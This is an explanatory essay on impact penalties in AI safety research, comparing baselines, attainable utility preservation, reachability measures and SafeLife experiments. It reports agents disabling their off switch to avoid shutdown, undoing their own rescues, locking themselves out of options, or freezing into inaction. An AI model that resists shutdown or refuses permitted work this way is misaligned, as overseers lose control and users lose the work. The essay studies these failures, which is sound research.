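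Armstrong and Levinstein try to avoid this by comparing probabilities. They would describe the world with millions or billions of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and ask whether switching on the AI changes how likely each combination of those facts is. Rain that the AI can't predict is about as likely with the AI as without it, so the rain adds little to the penalty. Lindner and colleagues thought this approach was promising, but in 2021 they knew of no working implementation.

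Using probabilities may also blur a distinction the agent needs. On AXRP, Krakovna described a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. If the person would have come, the agent should leave the dish for them. If not, the agent should not destroy it. She wanted to compare the agent's behaviour with what would actually have happened, because an average of the two cases doesn't show what the agent should do in either. For weather, however, averaging makes the comparison usable, and nobody seems to have found a baseline that handles both the weather and the sushi example.

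### How narrow the useful range of λ can be

Designers might hope to find a penalty weight λ that keeps the agent careful without stopping it from working. Suppose a careful plan earns 5, a careless plan that also spills chemicals earns 6, and doing nothing earns 0 and has no deviation. The agent chooses the careful plan only if λ is high enough that the careless plan scores worse than the careful one, and low enough that the careful plan still scores better than doing nothing.

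| Environment | Deviation of careful plan | Deviation of careless plan | λ at which the agent chooses the careful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1 | 0.8 | About 1.4 to 50 |
| Sensitive | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5 to 6.25 |
| Very sensitive | 0.95 | 1.0 | None |

In the calm environment, almost any sensible guess for λ works. As ordinary actions disturb the world more, the two plans' deviation scores become more similar, and the range of λ values that work closes from both ends. In the very sensitive environment, the agent chooses the careless plan when λ is below 6 and does nothing when it is above 6.

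A search that lowers λ until the agent completes its task can skip a narrow safe range. In the sensitive environment, a search that starts at 100 and goes down by 3 each time moves from 7, where the agent still does nothing, to 4, where it spills the chemicals. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a search that spends a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing and then jumps over the safe range into the dangerous one. They also think the safe range may not exist, because people will report and discuss anything noticeable an AI does, and this alone could affect economic policy and the future of AI.

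Even in a calm environment, no λ can correct a deviation measure that counts the wrong thing. In the chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues describe, the controller incurs a penalty for each kilogram of waste, compared with a baseline in which the plant is idle. One reaction produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless gas. The penalty is smaller for the toxic reaction. A high λ keeps the plant idle, but if λ is low enough for the plant to run, the controller may choose the toxic reaction and poison people nearby.

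Designers may also not notice that they have left the safe range. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers do not. In the vase and sushi experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose λ using a performance score that the agent never saw and that recorded whether the vase had survived. A designer in a real house or factory has no such score, and may learn that λ was too low only after something has broken.

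## Does comparing each action with doing nothing at that step remove the bias?

An agent with the inaction baseline keeps being penalized for a rescue long after making it, because the world is always compared with one in which the agent has done nothing since it was switched on. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but replaced the latest one with a no-op. Turner and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to stop agents from saving an item and then disposing of it.

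With this baseline, an agent no longer gains by undoing its finished work or by stopping changes that other people make. But it still passes up improvements that nobody requested, and it has no incentive to fix its own mistakes.

### Attainable utility preservation, step by step

Turner and colleagues built the new baseline into an algorithm called attainable utility preservation. It relies on the idea that very different goals often depend on the same things. A robot that wrecks a factory's equipment becomes worse at making every kind of widget, including kinds nobody has asked for. Designers can therefore protect goals they forgot to specify by having the agent preserve its ability to pursue other goals, even ones picked at random.

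The designers supply the specified reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent learns an action value Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total reward it could expect for that goal if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best at that goal. The agent then computes:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

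R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The penalty uses absolute values, so gains in ability count as much as losses. Dividing by the scale expresses the penalty as a fraction of what the agent could achieve by waiting, so a given λ has roughly the same effect in different environments. The no-op always has a penalty of zero.

Take Alice's robot, standing next to the vase on its way to the purple door. Suppose it has three auxiliary goals, with these made-up action values:

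| Action | Arrange flowers in the vase | Serve tea at the table | Reach the window | Sum of changes | Divided by the scale of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Walk around the vase | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Mend the wobbly table | 8 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.15 |

In this example, reaching the door is worth 1 by the short route and 0.996 by the longer one, which takes an extra step. At λ = 0.67, the default used by Turner and colleagues, walking through the vase scores 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 and walking around it scores 0.996 − 0.07 = 0.93. These scores leave out the penalties for the rest of the walk, which would be similar on both routes. Although nobody told the robot that vases matter, it goes around the vase at any λ above about 0.011.

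Mending the table earns the robot no specified reward and lowers its score by 0.10, so it leaves the table as it is. Alice would be pleased to have the table mended, but the calculation doesn't include her pleasure. The new baseline doesn't correct the robot's failure to make welcome changes like this one.

Turner and colleagues tested the algorithm in five small grid worlds, with 30 auxiliary goals drawn at random. Each world had one possible bad side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it or bumping into a pacing person. The score deducted 2 points for the side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction. Of the seven agents, only the one with the full algorithm got the best result in all five worlds. When the researchers changed only the baseline, to inaction, the agent rescued the vase from the conveyor belt and then put it back. In the crate world,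 as few as five random goals were enough to protect the crate.

### Paying once for each change

Suppose that rescuing the vase is a deviation of 0.3. With the inaction baseline, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.3λ at every step for as long as the vase stays whole, so it can reduce its total penalty by undoing the rescue. With the stepwise baseline, it incurs the 0.3λ penalty once, on the same step as it collects its reward. At the next step, doing nothing leaves the vase off the belt, so the rescued vase is now part of the baseline. Putting it back would be a new deviation and would add a penalty of roughly another 0.3λ.

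Krakovna and colleagues found the same effect in their own vase test. With the stepwise baseline, the agent left the vase safe under every deviation measure they tried.

The stepwise baseline also handles some of the stranger cases. An agent that drained a marsh ten years ago is not penalized for leaving it dry, but it would be penalized for flooding the village that has grown up there. An agent that cured a patient has no incentive to keep her from going back to work, because she would go back if the agent now did nothing. Turner and colleagues wanted the baseline to allow for such responses by other people.

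The stepwise baseline favours improvements that last by themselves over ones that someone has to maintain, whatever their value to the people affected. An agent that cleans a river by mending a broken pipe is penalised once, but an agent that has to run a filter every day is penalised every day, because each day is compared with one on which it left the filter off.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes the agent's incentive to break a vase it has rescued, but it also removes the incentive to fix its own mistakes. Suppose a robot knocks over a tin of paint. One step later, the baseline is a floor covered in paint, because doing nothing would leave the paint there. Mopping it up is penalized because it changes what the robot could do in the room, and the specified reward gives no reward for mopping. The inaction baseline would have given the robot a reason to clean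 up, since the floor would still be clean if it had never acted. With the stepwise baseline, the result of each action becomes the new status quo as soon as the agent has acted. People can still add cleaning up the paint to the reward, but they have to notice the spill first.

### Effects that arrive later

Comparing only the immediate results of an action and the no-op also misses delayed harm. Victoria Krakovna gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is still intact. When it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the last step, so no action is penalized for breaking it.

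The standard remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what would happen if the agent took the no-op from now on. The agent compares a forecast from the state it has just reached with one from the baseline state. The vase shatters in the first forecast, but the agent is still holding it in the second, so letting go incurs the penalty immediately.

Researchers have done this in different ways. Turner and colleagues compared the two forecasts nine steps after the start of the episode, which is simple but misses anything that breaks later. Krakovna and colleagues took a weighted average over all future steps:

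RV(s) = (1 − γ) · (V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …)

Here s₀ is the state where the forecast begins, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing. V is the value of a state for one auxiliary goal. The discount factor γ makes later steps count less. At γ = 0.99, a vase that breaks after two steps counts 98% as much as one that breaks at once, and a vase that breaks after a hundred steps counts 37% as much.

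Rollouts matter most when the agent could postpone an action. In one of the grid worlds, a switch turns the agent off unless the agent disables it within the first two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the action value assumes that the agent will pursue this goal optimally from the next step, when it would disable the switch. The penalty is tiny because the two values differ by only 1. In a rollout, the agent keeps doing nothing until it is turned off, so the penalty reflects the loss of nearly the whole 250. The algorithm disabled the switch when run without rollouts and left it alone when run with them.

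But a rollout assumes that the agent stops acting halfway through whatever it was doing. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing in such a forecast, so it is penalized for a fall that would never have happened. They suggest forecasting with the policy the agent will actually follow. That would penalize the jump more fairly, but the forecast would then depend on a policy that the penalty is supposed to shape.

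### Running a red light

In another of Vika's examples, a car has to drive along a straight road to point B. Once it has accelerated, it keeps moving unless it brakes. A pedestrian is crossing ahead of it at a red light. Suppose reaching B is worth 10, the difference between a dead pedestrian and a living one is a deviation of 0.8, and nothing else counts. The agent uses the stepwise baseline with rollouts.

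| Plan | Penalty on setting off | Penalty at the light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive through the red light | 0.8λ | 0 | 10 − 0.8λ |
| Stop at the light, then drive on | 0.8λ | 0.8λ | 10 − 1.6λ |

When the car sets off, the agent receives a penalty for the collision because the forecast has the car coasting into the pedestrian. This penalty applies whether or not the agent later stops. Once the car is moving, doing nothing leads to a collision, so the collision is the baseline. Braking saves the pedestrian, but it deviates from that baseline and so adds another penalty of 0.8λ.

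The car runs the red light when λ is below 12.5 and never leaves home when λ is above it. No positive λ makes it stop for the pedestrian. Even if braking had no downside, the agent would have no reason to brake. The inaction baseline does provide a reason. The pedestrian is alive in the world where the car never moved, so a collision would incur a penalty at every step afterwards.

The same is true of the open front door, so the agent has no reason to close it. Vika concludes that no version of the stepwise baseline can avoid this problem. An agent that never has a reason to reverse its own actions also has no reason to reverse those it took only as a means to an end.

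That seems right to me only in part for practical machines: a designer can always write the highway code into the reward.

 But designers adopt impact penalties precisely to cover the dangers they did not think to write down.

### When doing nothing means a crash

Krakovna and colleagues observe that when an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would let the car leave the road. If the agent spills coffee over the seats, the spill adds nothing to the penalty, because a crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. But steering round the bend counts as a deviation, because it prevents the crash. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) remark in *SafeLife 1.0* that such an agent may conclude that the least disruptive action is to let go of the wheel.

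The inaction baseline avoids this if the car was parked when the agent started. It fails in the same way if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, as Lindner and colleagues note. They regard safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

Vika told a commenter that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. That is a fair description, but in the winding-road example the agent still compares every action with a crash. Designers can choose a more sensible default than the no-op, as *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) does when it compares surgery with medication, but someone has to know what that default is.

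### Paying to limit its own choices

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, raised a different objection in a comment on Vika's post. He argued that the stepwise penalty makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it would give something up now to restrict what it can do later.

A hypothetical robot has one auxiliary goal, pressing a red button, which it does not intend to press. The value of this goal is 1 at the button and falls by 10% with each step away from it. To do its task, the robot must walk six steps across a room. It starts four steps from the button, passes within one step of it, and ends four steps away. The value rises from 0.66 to 0.90 and falls back to 0.66, and every change adds to the robot's penalty. Without the scaling or any discounting of later penalties, the total penalty is about 0.49λ.

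Now suppose the robot first switches on a lock that stops it from pressing the button for ten steps. The value immediately drops to 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, for a penalty of 0.31λ. The walk then adds no penalty, because the robot could get back to the button from anywhere in the room before the lock opens, so no step changes how soon it could press it. Locking itself out first cuts the robot's total penalty from 0.49λ to 0.31λ.

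The lock benefits nobody, and if Alice decides halfway through that she wants the button pressed, she has to wait. The problem comes from measuring deviation by the best the agent could do, which lets the agent lower its penalty by changing what it is able to do. The other baselines have the same weakness when combined with such a measure, so this problem is not a reason to return to them.

### SafeLife

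Grid worlds with a single vase show an incentive clearly, but they give little evidence of how often it matters in a more complex environment. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to provide one. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living square dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. Small disturbances can spread a long way under these rules.

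The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy living squares next to it. It earns 3 points for each living square it adds in a marked area, 1 for each red square it removes, and 1 for reaching the exit. It earns nothing for green patterns, many of which collapse if it walks through them. The side-effect score measures how much the arrangement of green squares at the end of the episode differs from what it would have been if the agent had never acted. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow squares at random. To allow for this randomness, the score compares averages over 1,000 time steps with and without the agent's actions.

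The first agents with an impact penalty used the starting-state baseline. They did tolerably in levels where nothing moved by itself, but much worse in levels with spawners. Wainwright and Eckersley report that such an agent would destroy a spawner rather than let it produce new patterns. Larger penalties left the agents inactive.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, using a single auxiliary goal unrelated to the task. They trained a small neural network on 100,000 steps of random exploration to compress each view of the grid into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning action values for this goal. It then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Two of the four tasks used different schedules.

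The researchers compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty, one used a cruder random function of its view as its auxiliary goal, and one was penalized for every square that differed from its starting state. The table compares the main agent with proximal policy optimization, the stronger of the usual training methods without a penalty.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
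| Create patterns, few green squares | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove red squares | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Create patterns, many green squares | Lower | 63% as many |
| Create patterns among spawners | 111% as much | 39% as many |

The agent with the starting-state penalty disturbed even less in two of the three tasks without spawners, but it earned less reward in all three. It had an advantage on the side-effect score in these tasks because the score uses the world without the agent as its baseline, and when nothing else moves, that world is almost the same as the starting state. In tasks with spawners, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

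These results are good for such an arbitrary auxiliary goal, and they surprised the researchers, but they have limits. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase as the number of training levels grew. Using four or eight auxiliary goals did not help, and nobody could explain why. Raising λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar collapse, in which agents trained only on a penalty for breaking rules never completed the task.

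All of this work is old by the field's standards. Marklund and colleagues, in November 2026, still rely on papers from 2020 or earlier to describe the no-op baseline, and nobody seems to have repeated the SafeLife comparison with newer agents. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the comparison with a baseline action but raises λ after each harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones.

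### A person in a vat

None of these tests could have detected an agent passing up improvements, because an agent that did its task and otherwise didn't intervene would lose no points for it. In SafeLife, every change to a green pattern counts against the agent. If the agent fenced in spawners that were about to overrun a green pattern, the surviving pattern would differ from the world without the agent and would worsen the agent's score. Each of the five grid worlds deducts points for one bad side effect and awards none for a good one. Rescuing the vase is an improvement, but the agent receives a reward for it.

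How much this matters depends on the purpose of the penalty. In the discussion of Vika's post, Alex Turner distinguished between stopping very capable agents from seizing power and preventing everyday side effects such as broken vases. He mostly works on the first, and he thinks the second is hopeless without it, at least for superhuman agents. Someone with that priority might accept an agent that leaves many tables unmended, but unmended tables matter more for a household robot.

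One later experiment does include a good deed that nobody requested. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) based their scene on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen into it. Their agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats but receives no reward for freeing the person trapped inside one.

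In the simplest layout with a trapped person, the vat stood on the shortest path. An agent with no penalty freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, and an agent with a stepwise penalty on side effects did so in 0.3%. The unpenalised agent smashed the vat only because it was in the way, and it rescued nobody when the person's vat stood off to the side. The penalty worked as its designers wanted when the vat was empty, raising the share of vats left whole from 3.8% to 99.5%, but it had no means of telling an empty vat from an occupied one.

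Tong and colleagues restored the rescues by adding a second incentive. The agent could get stuck in a vat itself, and it used that experience to estimate how badly off the trapped person was. With both incentives, it freed the person in 99.8% of episodes, even when that meant going out of its way, and still left 99.2% of empty vats intact. The penalty still counted each rescue as damage, but the agent freed the person because the added incentive was larger.

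## Does penalising lost options instead of change leave room for improvement?

Alice's robot left the wobbly table alone because mending it would have made serving tea easier, and attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, the robot could mend the table freely, but walking through the vase would still incur a penalty of 0.40λ for the lost chance to arrange flowers. For many changes, this would protect what people have while letting the robot add to it. But the robot would still have no reason of its own to make improvements, and some of the best ones permanently remove options.

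### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

Krakovna and colleagues measure options by asking which states the agent could still bring about. They define the reachability of state y from state x as:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over the agent's policies. The discount factor γ makes distant states count as harder to reach. When γ = 1, R is the probability that the agent ever reaches y under the best policy.

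Two deviation measures follow from this. Unreachability looks only at the way back to the baseline state b:

d(s, b) = 1 − R(s; b)

Relative reachability looks at every state x, and averages how much harder each has become to reach from the current state s than it would be from the baseline:

d(s, b) = (1/n) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all n states x

Krakovna and colleagues consider a room with two vases, each of which the agent can break. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Here the baseline is the state with both vases whole, and γ = 1.

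| Current state | States the agent can still reach | States lost | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | All four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First broken | First broken, both broken | 2 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Both broken | Both broken | 3 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Breaking the first vase already raises the unreachability penalty to its maximum, so the agent has no reason to spare the second. With relative reachability, breaking the second vase adds another 0.25 to the penalty.

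The improvement fades quickly as the number of vases grows. Each breakage halves the number of arrangements the agent can still reach, so breaking k vases gives a deviation of 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first breakage adds 0.5, the tenth about 0.001, and the hundredth almost nothing. An attainable utility penalty with one auxiliary goal for each vase would count every breakage equally.

The two measures led to different outcomes in a test where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move. On the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner, where the box is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right, where the box can still be moved later. The agent still cannot restore the exact starting state, because after pushing the box back it is standing on the other side of the box.

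Unreachability is therefore 1 on both routes, and the agent takes the short one. The unreachability penalty scored 0 with the starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with all three, because a box in a corner rules out many more states than a box pushed to the right.

### Gains, losses and the off switch

Both of the successful measures are cases of a more general formula, which Krakovna and colleagues call a value difference:

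d(s, b) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Each x is something the agent might want to bring about, which is a state in relative reachability and an auxiliary goal in attainable utility. Vₓ is how well the agent could bring x about from a given state, and wₓ is the weight of x in the total. The function f determines whether gains count. Only losses count if f(z) = max(z, 0), while gains count too if f(z) = |z|.

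The room with two vases shows how much the penalty depends on f. Suppose the first vase is about to fall and the agent catches it. In the inaction baseline that vase is broken, so the agent has kept two states reachable that would otherwise have been lost. A penalty on losses alone is zero, but a penalty on all changes is 0.5λ, the same as for smashing a vase that would have survived.

Penalising only lost options seems clearly better for an agent meant to leave room for improvement, but with the inaction baseline, the agents penalised this way were also the ones that disabled their off switch. The formula does not distinguish rescuing a vase from avoiding shutdown, because both leave more states reachable than the baseline does.

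The same gap extends beyond switches. A robot that copies every key in an office building gains access to many rooms and loses access to none, so a penalty that counts only losses would be zero. Counting gains as well would discourage the copying, but Krakovna and colleagues accept that it would also hinder desirable change more than counting losses alone.

The choice of baseline matters here too. With the starting-state baseline, every agent left the switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible, but most of the penalties also made the agent take the customer's sushi. The results for the inaction baseline did not carry over to another test world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of reaching the end of the episode. So the evidence that counting gains makes agents accept shutdown comes from one small environment and depends on how its designers represented shutdown.

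Designers could also let gains offset losses. Krakovna and colleagues consider this for empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over what happens next. An agent penalised for a fall in its total control could make up for one loss with an unrelated gain. If it swapped the sushi on the belt for a vase, its control might stay the same, and it would not be penalised for the destruction. Comparing states one by one catches the swap, but then no improvement, however large, can make up for a lost option.

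For a household robot with limited abilities, it seems better to penalise only lost options and add a separate safeguard for the off switch. For an agent that could keep itself running in ways its designers had not foreseen, the case for penalising all changes is stronger, even though some broken tables would go unmended.

### Permanent benefits and temporary harms

Reversibility is a poor guide to whether a change is good. If the vases in the four-state example were instead two infectious diseases that an agent could eradicate and nobody could bring back, the arithmetic would be the same. Ending one disease would give a deviation of 0.5 and ending both would give 0.75, because the agent could no longer reach the states in which people catch them. The losses-only version would also penalise eradication, since it removes options.

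Many harms are reversible. Suppose a robot locks Alice out of her kitchen and keeps the key. The robot can still unlock the door at any time, so at γ = 1 it has lost no states and the deviation is zero. Alice has lost the use of her kitchen, but the formula counts only the states that the robot can reach. At γ = 0.99 the robot would incur a small penalty for the steps needed to unlock the door, but it would incur about the same penalty for any harmless change that took as long to undo.

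Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. Suppose the last breeding pair of a bird species will die this winter unless somebody feeds them. The inaction baseline already includes the extinction, so an agent using it can let the birds die without penalty. A losses-only penalty at least lets the agent feed them freely, provided that feeding them removes no other options. A penalty on all changes penalises the agent for saving the species, because the rescue makes otherwise unreachable states reachable. The starting-state baseline would give the agent a reason to save the birds, but the same reason makes it take away the sushi.

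Penalising lost options would only partly solve the problem in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example. The penalty in that example depended on the weight of the waste, so the controller could prefer a little poison to a larger amount of harmless gas. If the poison killed all the fish in a river, relative reachability would penalise the loss of every state with living fish. But the plant also cannot gather up the harmless gas once it has spread through the air, and relative reachability penalises the loss of possible arrangements of gas in the same way as the loss of any other states.

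Lindner and colleagues' example of costless carbon capture depends on similar details. If the controller stores the gas in a tank that it could open again, the losses-only measure at γ = 1 registers no loss, so the controller can capture the gas without penalty. If it turns the gas permanently into stone, it is penalised for the states it can no longer reach, even though the climate benefits either way. Lindner and colleagues grant that such welcome surprises may be unlikely, but they think designers should include them in the analysis.

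Weights could correct some of this. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people want to keep within reach, and learning the weights from human feedback. If every state in which the disease exists has a weight of zero, the agent incurs no penalty for eradicating it. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about attainable utility, where designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what they value. But designers would then have to describe what people want across every situation the agent might create, and the penalty was meant to make that unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues regard the problem as open. They also suggest a more modest use for the penalty, in which the agent asks its designers for feedback when the penalty is high, particularly when it conflicts with the task reward.

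### The value of waiting

There is still reason to give irreversibility some weight. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave the classic economic argument for caution before an irreversible choice. If people are unsure what a project will do and expect to know more later, they lose the chance to use that knowledge by going ahead now. Arrow and Fisher called this value of waiting "quasi-option value".

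*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out a simple version with two periods. To give it numbers, suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide later, and nobody can remove the dam once it is built. In the first period the dam is worth 10. In the second it is worth 100 with probability 0.6, but with probability 0.4 it does damage worth 80, perhaps because the valley turns out to contain plants of medical value. If the government waits, researchers will find out which is true before it decides again.

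| Plan | If the dam is good (60%) | If the dam is bad (40%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 + 100 | 10 − 80 | 38 |
| Build in the second period without learning more | 100 | −80 | 28 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 100 | 0 | 60 |

The right comparison is 38 with 60, so the government should wait. A planner who forgot about the research would compare 38 with 28 and build at once. The value of waiting is 60 − 28 = 32, which here equals the chance of damage times its size, 0.4 × 80.

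*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the general proof that this value is never negative. The value is the average payoff from the best choices people make after hearing the news, minus the best average payoff they could get by choosing beforehand. Choosing afterwards cannot be worse, because people could ignore the news and make the same choice they would have made before it.

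Building now can still be the better choice. If the dam were worth 40 in the first period, building now would give 68 and waiting would still give 60. The value of waiting would remain 32, but the government would give up 40 to get it. Fisher and Hanemann point out that an earlier critic had confused the value of waiting with the net advantage of waiting, which can be negative. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's point that irreversible actions are sometimes right, and that irreversibility is one cost to balance against the benefits.

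Waiting also loses its value if one of the conditions for it is missing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, lists three: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If no research were coming, the government would be right to compare 38 with 28 and build. It should also build now if another project would take over the site next year, because inaction would then be irreversible too, and waiting would leave it with 0 instead of 60.

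Sometimes people can learn only by acting. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil to extract. This strengthens the case for some development, though perhaps only a few wells. Fisher and Hanemann believe that researchers can more often learn about environmental damage without going ahead with the development, for instance by studying a valley's plants before anyone floods it.

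An impact penalty can act as a rough substitute for this calculation. Fisher and Hanemann describe the value of waiting as a tax on development that would correct a planner who ignored future information. In the dam example, the correct tax is 32. A reachability penalty also taxes irreversible actions, but its size depends on λ and the number of lost states, not on the odds of damage or whether anyone will learn anything.

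The mismatch is clearest once the research is finished. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. An agent with a fixed λ keeps applying the same penalty after the information has arrived. Suppose its penalty for building the dam is 32, and the researchers report that the dam is certainly worth 20 and harms nothing. Waiting now has no value, but the agent still refuses to build.

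### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues give a related reason for protecting options in their 2020 paper on future tasks. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, if the robot breaks the vase, it cannot later put flowers in it.

Their agent therefore earns extra reward for being able to complete a future task, which the program picks at random from all possible goal states. To filter these tasks by the baseline, the program imagines two agents, one starting from the actual world and the other from the world as it would be if the agent had followed the baseline policy since the start. Both head for the same goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. In a world without chance events, the value of the task is:

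γ^max(n, n′)

Here n is the number of steps from the actual world and n′ is the number from the baseline world. If either imagined agent can never arrive, the value is zero. The table shows made-up cases with γ = 0.99.

| Future task | Steps from actual world | Steps from baseline world | Value without the baseline | Value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in a vase that is whole in both worlds | 5 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
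| Put flowers in a vase the agent has broken | Impossible | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve sushi the agent has taken from the belt | 4 | Impossible | 0.96 | 0 |

Without the baseline, the agent has a strong incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues analyse a world with two states, where doing nothing leads permanently from the first to the second. At γ = 0.99, the agent has an incentive to keep the world in the first state unless tasks set in the second are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks set in the first.

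The baseline removes the credit for improvements along with the credit for interference. Saving the last pair of birds is like taking the sushi, since tasks involving the birds are possible in the actual world but impossible in the baseline world. Mending the table is like the first row, because it shortens the robot's route to serving tea, but the value still depends on the longer route in the baseline world. Krakovna and colleagues show that without chance events, this method creates the same incentives as losses-only relative reachability. The agent can make improvements without penalty as long as it keeps the old options open, but it gets no credit for them.

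The experiments compared this method with a simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state. They used the box, a vase on the shortest path, and versions of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. The agent had to collect coins, which disappear for good, and it could reach them faster by pushing boxes where nobody could move them again. The numbers are side effects per episode.

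| Extra reward | Vase | One box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact calculation | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The simpler reward worked only where the agent could finish its task without doing anything irreversible. Once the agent had collected a coin, it could no longer return to the starting state, so trapping boxes lost it no further reward. The future-task agent still had other options to protect. It also collected its coins, because the researchers set the extra reward as high as they could without stopping the exact agents from completing the task.

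These results show that an agent can make necessary irreversible changes while avoiding needless ones, but they don't test whether it would make good changes nobody had asked for, because these worlds offered none. The neural network's error rate also rose with the size of the puzzle, and a three-box puzzle is far simpler than a kitchen.

Krakovna wanted a comparison with what would actually have happened. In worlds with chance events, this is possible in a simulator that replays the same random outcomes, but she and her colleagues know of no clear way to do it outside a simulator.

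### Learning what can be undone

All these methods need to know which states an agent can reach from which others, and computing this for every pair is infeasible in a large world. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) proposed estimating it from experience. If smashed vases always come after whole ones, smashing is probably irreversible, but if open and closed doors appear in either order, opening a door probably isn't.

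A neural network learns to predict which of two observations came first. It trains on shuffled pairs from the same run, taken no more than a set number of steps apart. A prediction near 50% suggests that the agent can go back and forth between the two, and one near 100% suggests that it can't.

The agent can use this estimate in two ways. In the first, it is penalised for steps that look hard to reverse but may still take them if the reward is large enough. In the second, the program vetoes any action whose estimated reversibility falls below a threshold and draws new actions until one passes. Grinsztajn and colleagues recommend the veto where safety comes first, but it would also forbid eradicating a disease, however many lives that saved. They observe that irreversibility can be good, because it can remove a risk permanently, and that designers could reward irreversible steps instead of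 penalising them, though designers couldn't tell from the estimate alone when to do so.

In the experiments, caution mostly helped. In a world where walking on grass spoiled it, the veto kept the agent on a stone path throughout training, though the agent learned the task more slowly. In Sokoban, an agent with the penalty learned to solve all 1,000 test levels consistently, and did better than the same agent without the penalty. The network correctly classified one push as reversible even though it took at least 17 moves to undo.

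In the most striking result, an agent that moved at random, but with the veto, kept a pole balanced on a cart, seemingly without limit, in a test capped at 50,000 steps. Two standard learning agents lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. But balancing a pole means keeping things as they are, and trapping a box in Sokoban usually makes the level unsolvable. In tasks like these, preserving options is nearly the same as doing the job.

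The estimates also reflect the habits of whoever produced the experience. If an office moved its desks once and never moved them back, the records would contain only one order, and the network might rate the move as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues try to avoid this by training on agents that keep changing their behaviour and act with some randomness, but their mathematical guarantee is weak. If the agent takes every available action with a probability of at least 10%, an action that takes three steps to undo is guaranteed a score of at least 0.0005, on a scale where easily reversed actions score about 0.5. The veto on the grass used a threshold of 0.2, so it could still reject such an action despite the guarantee.

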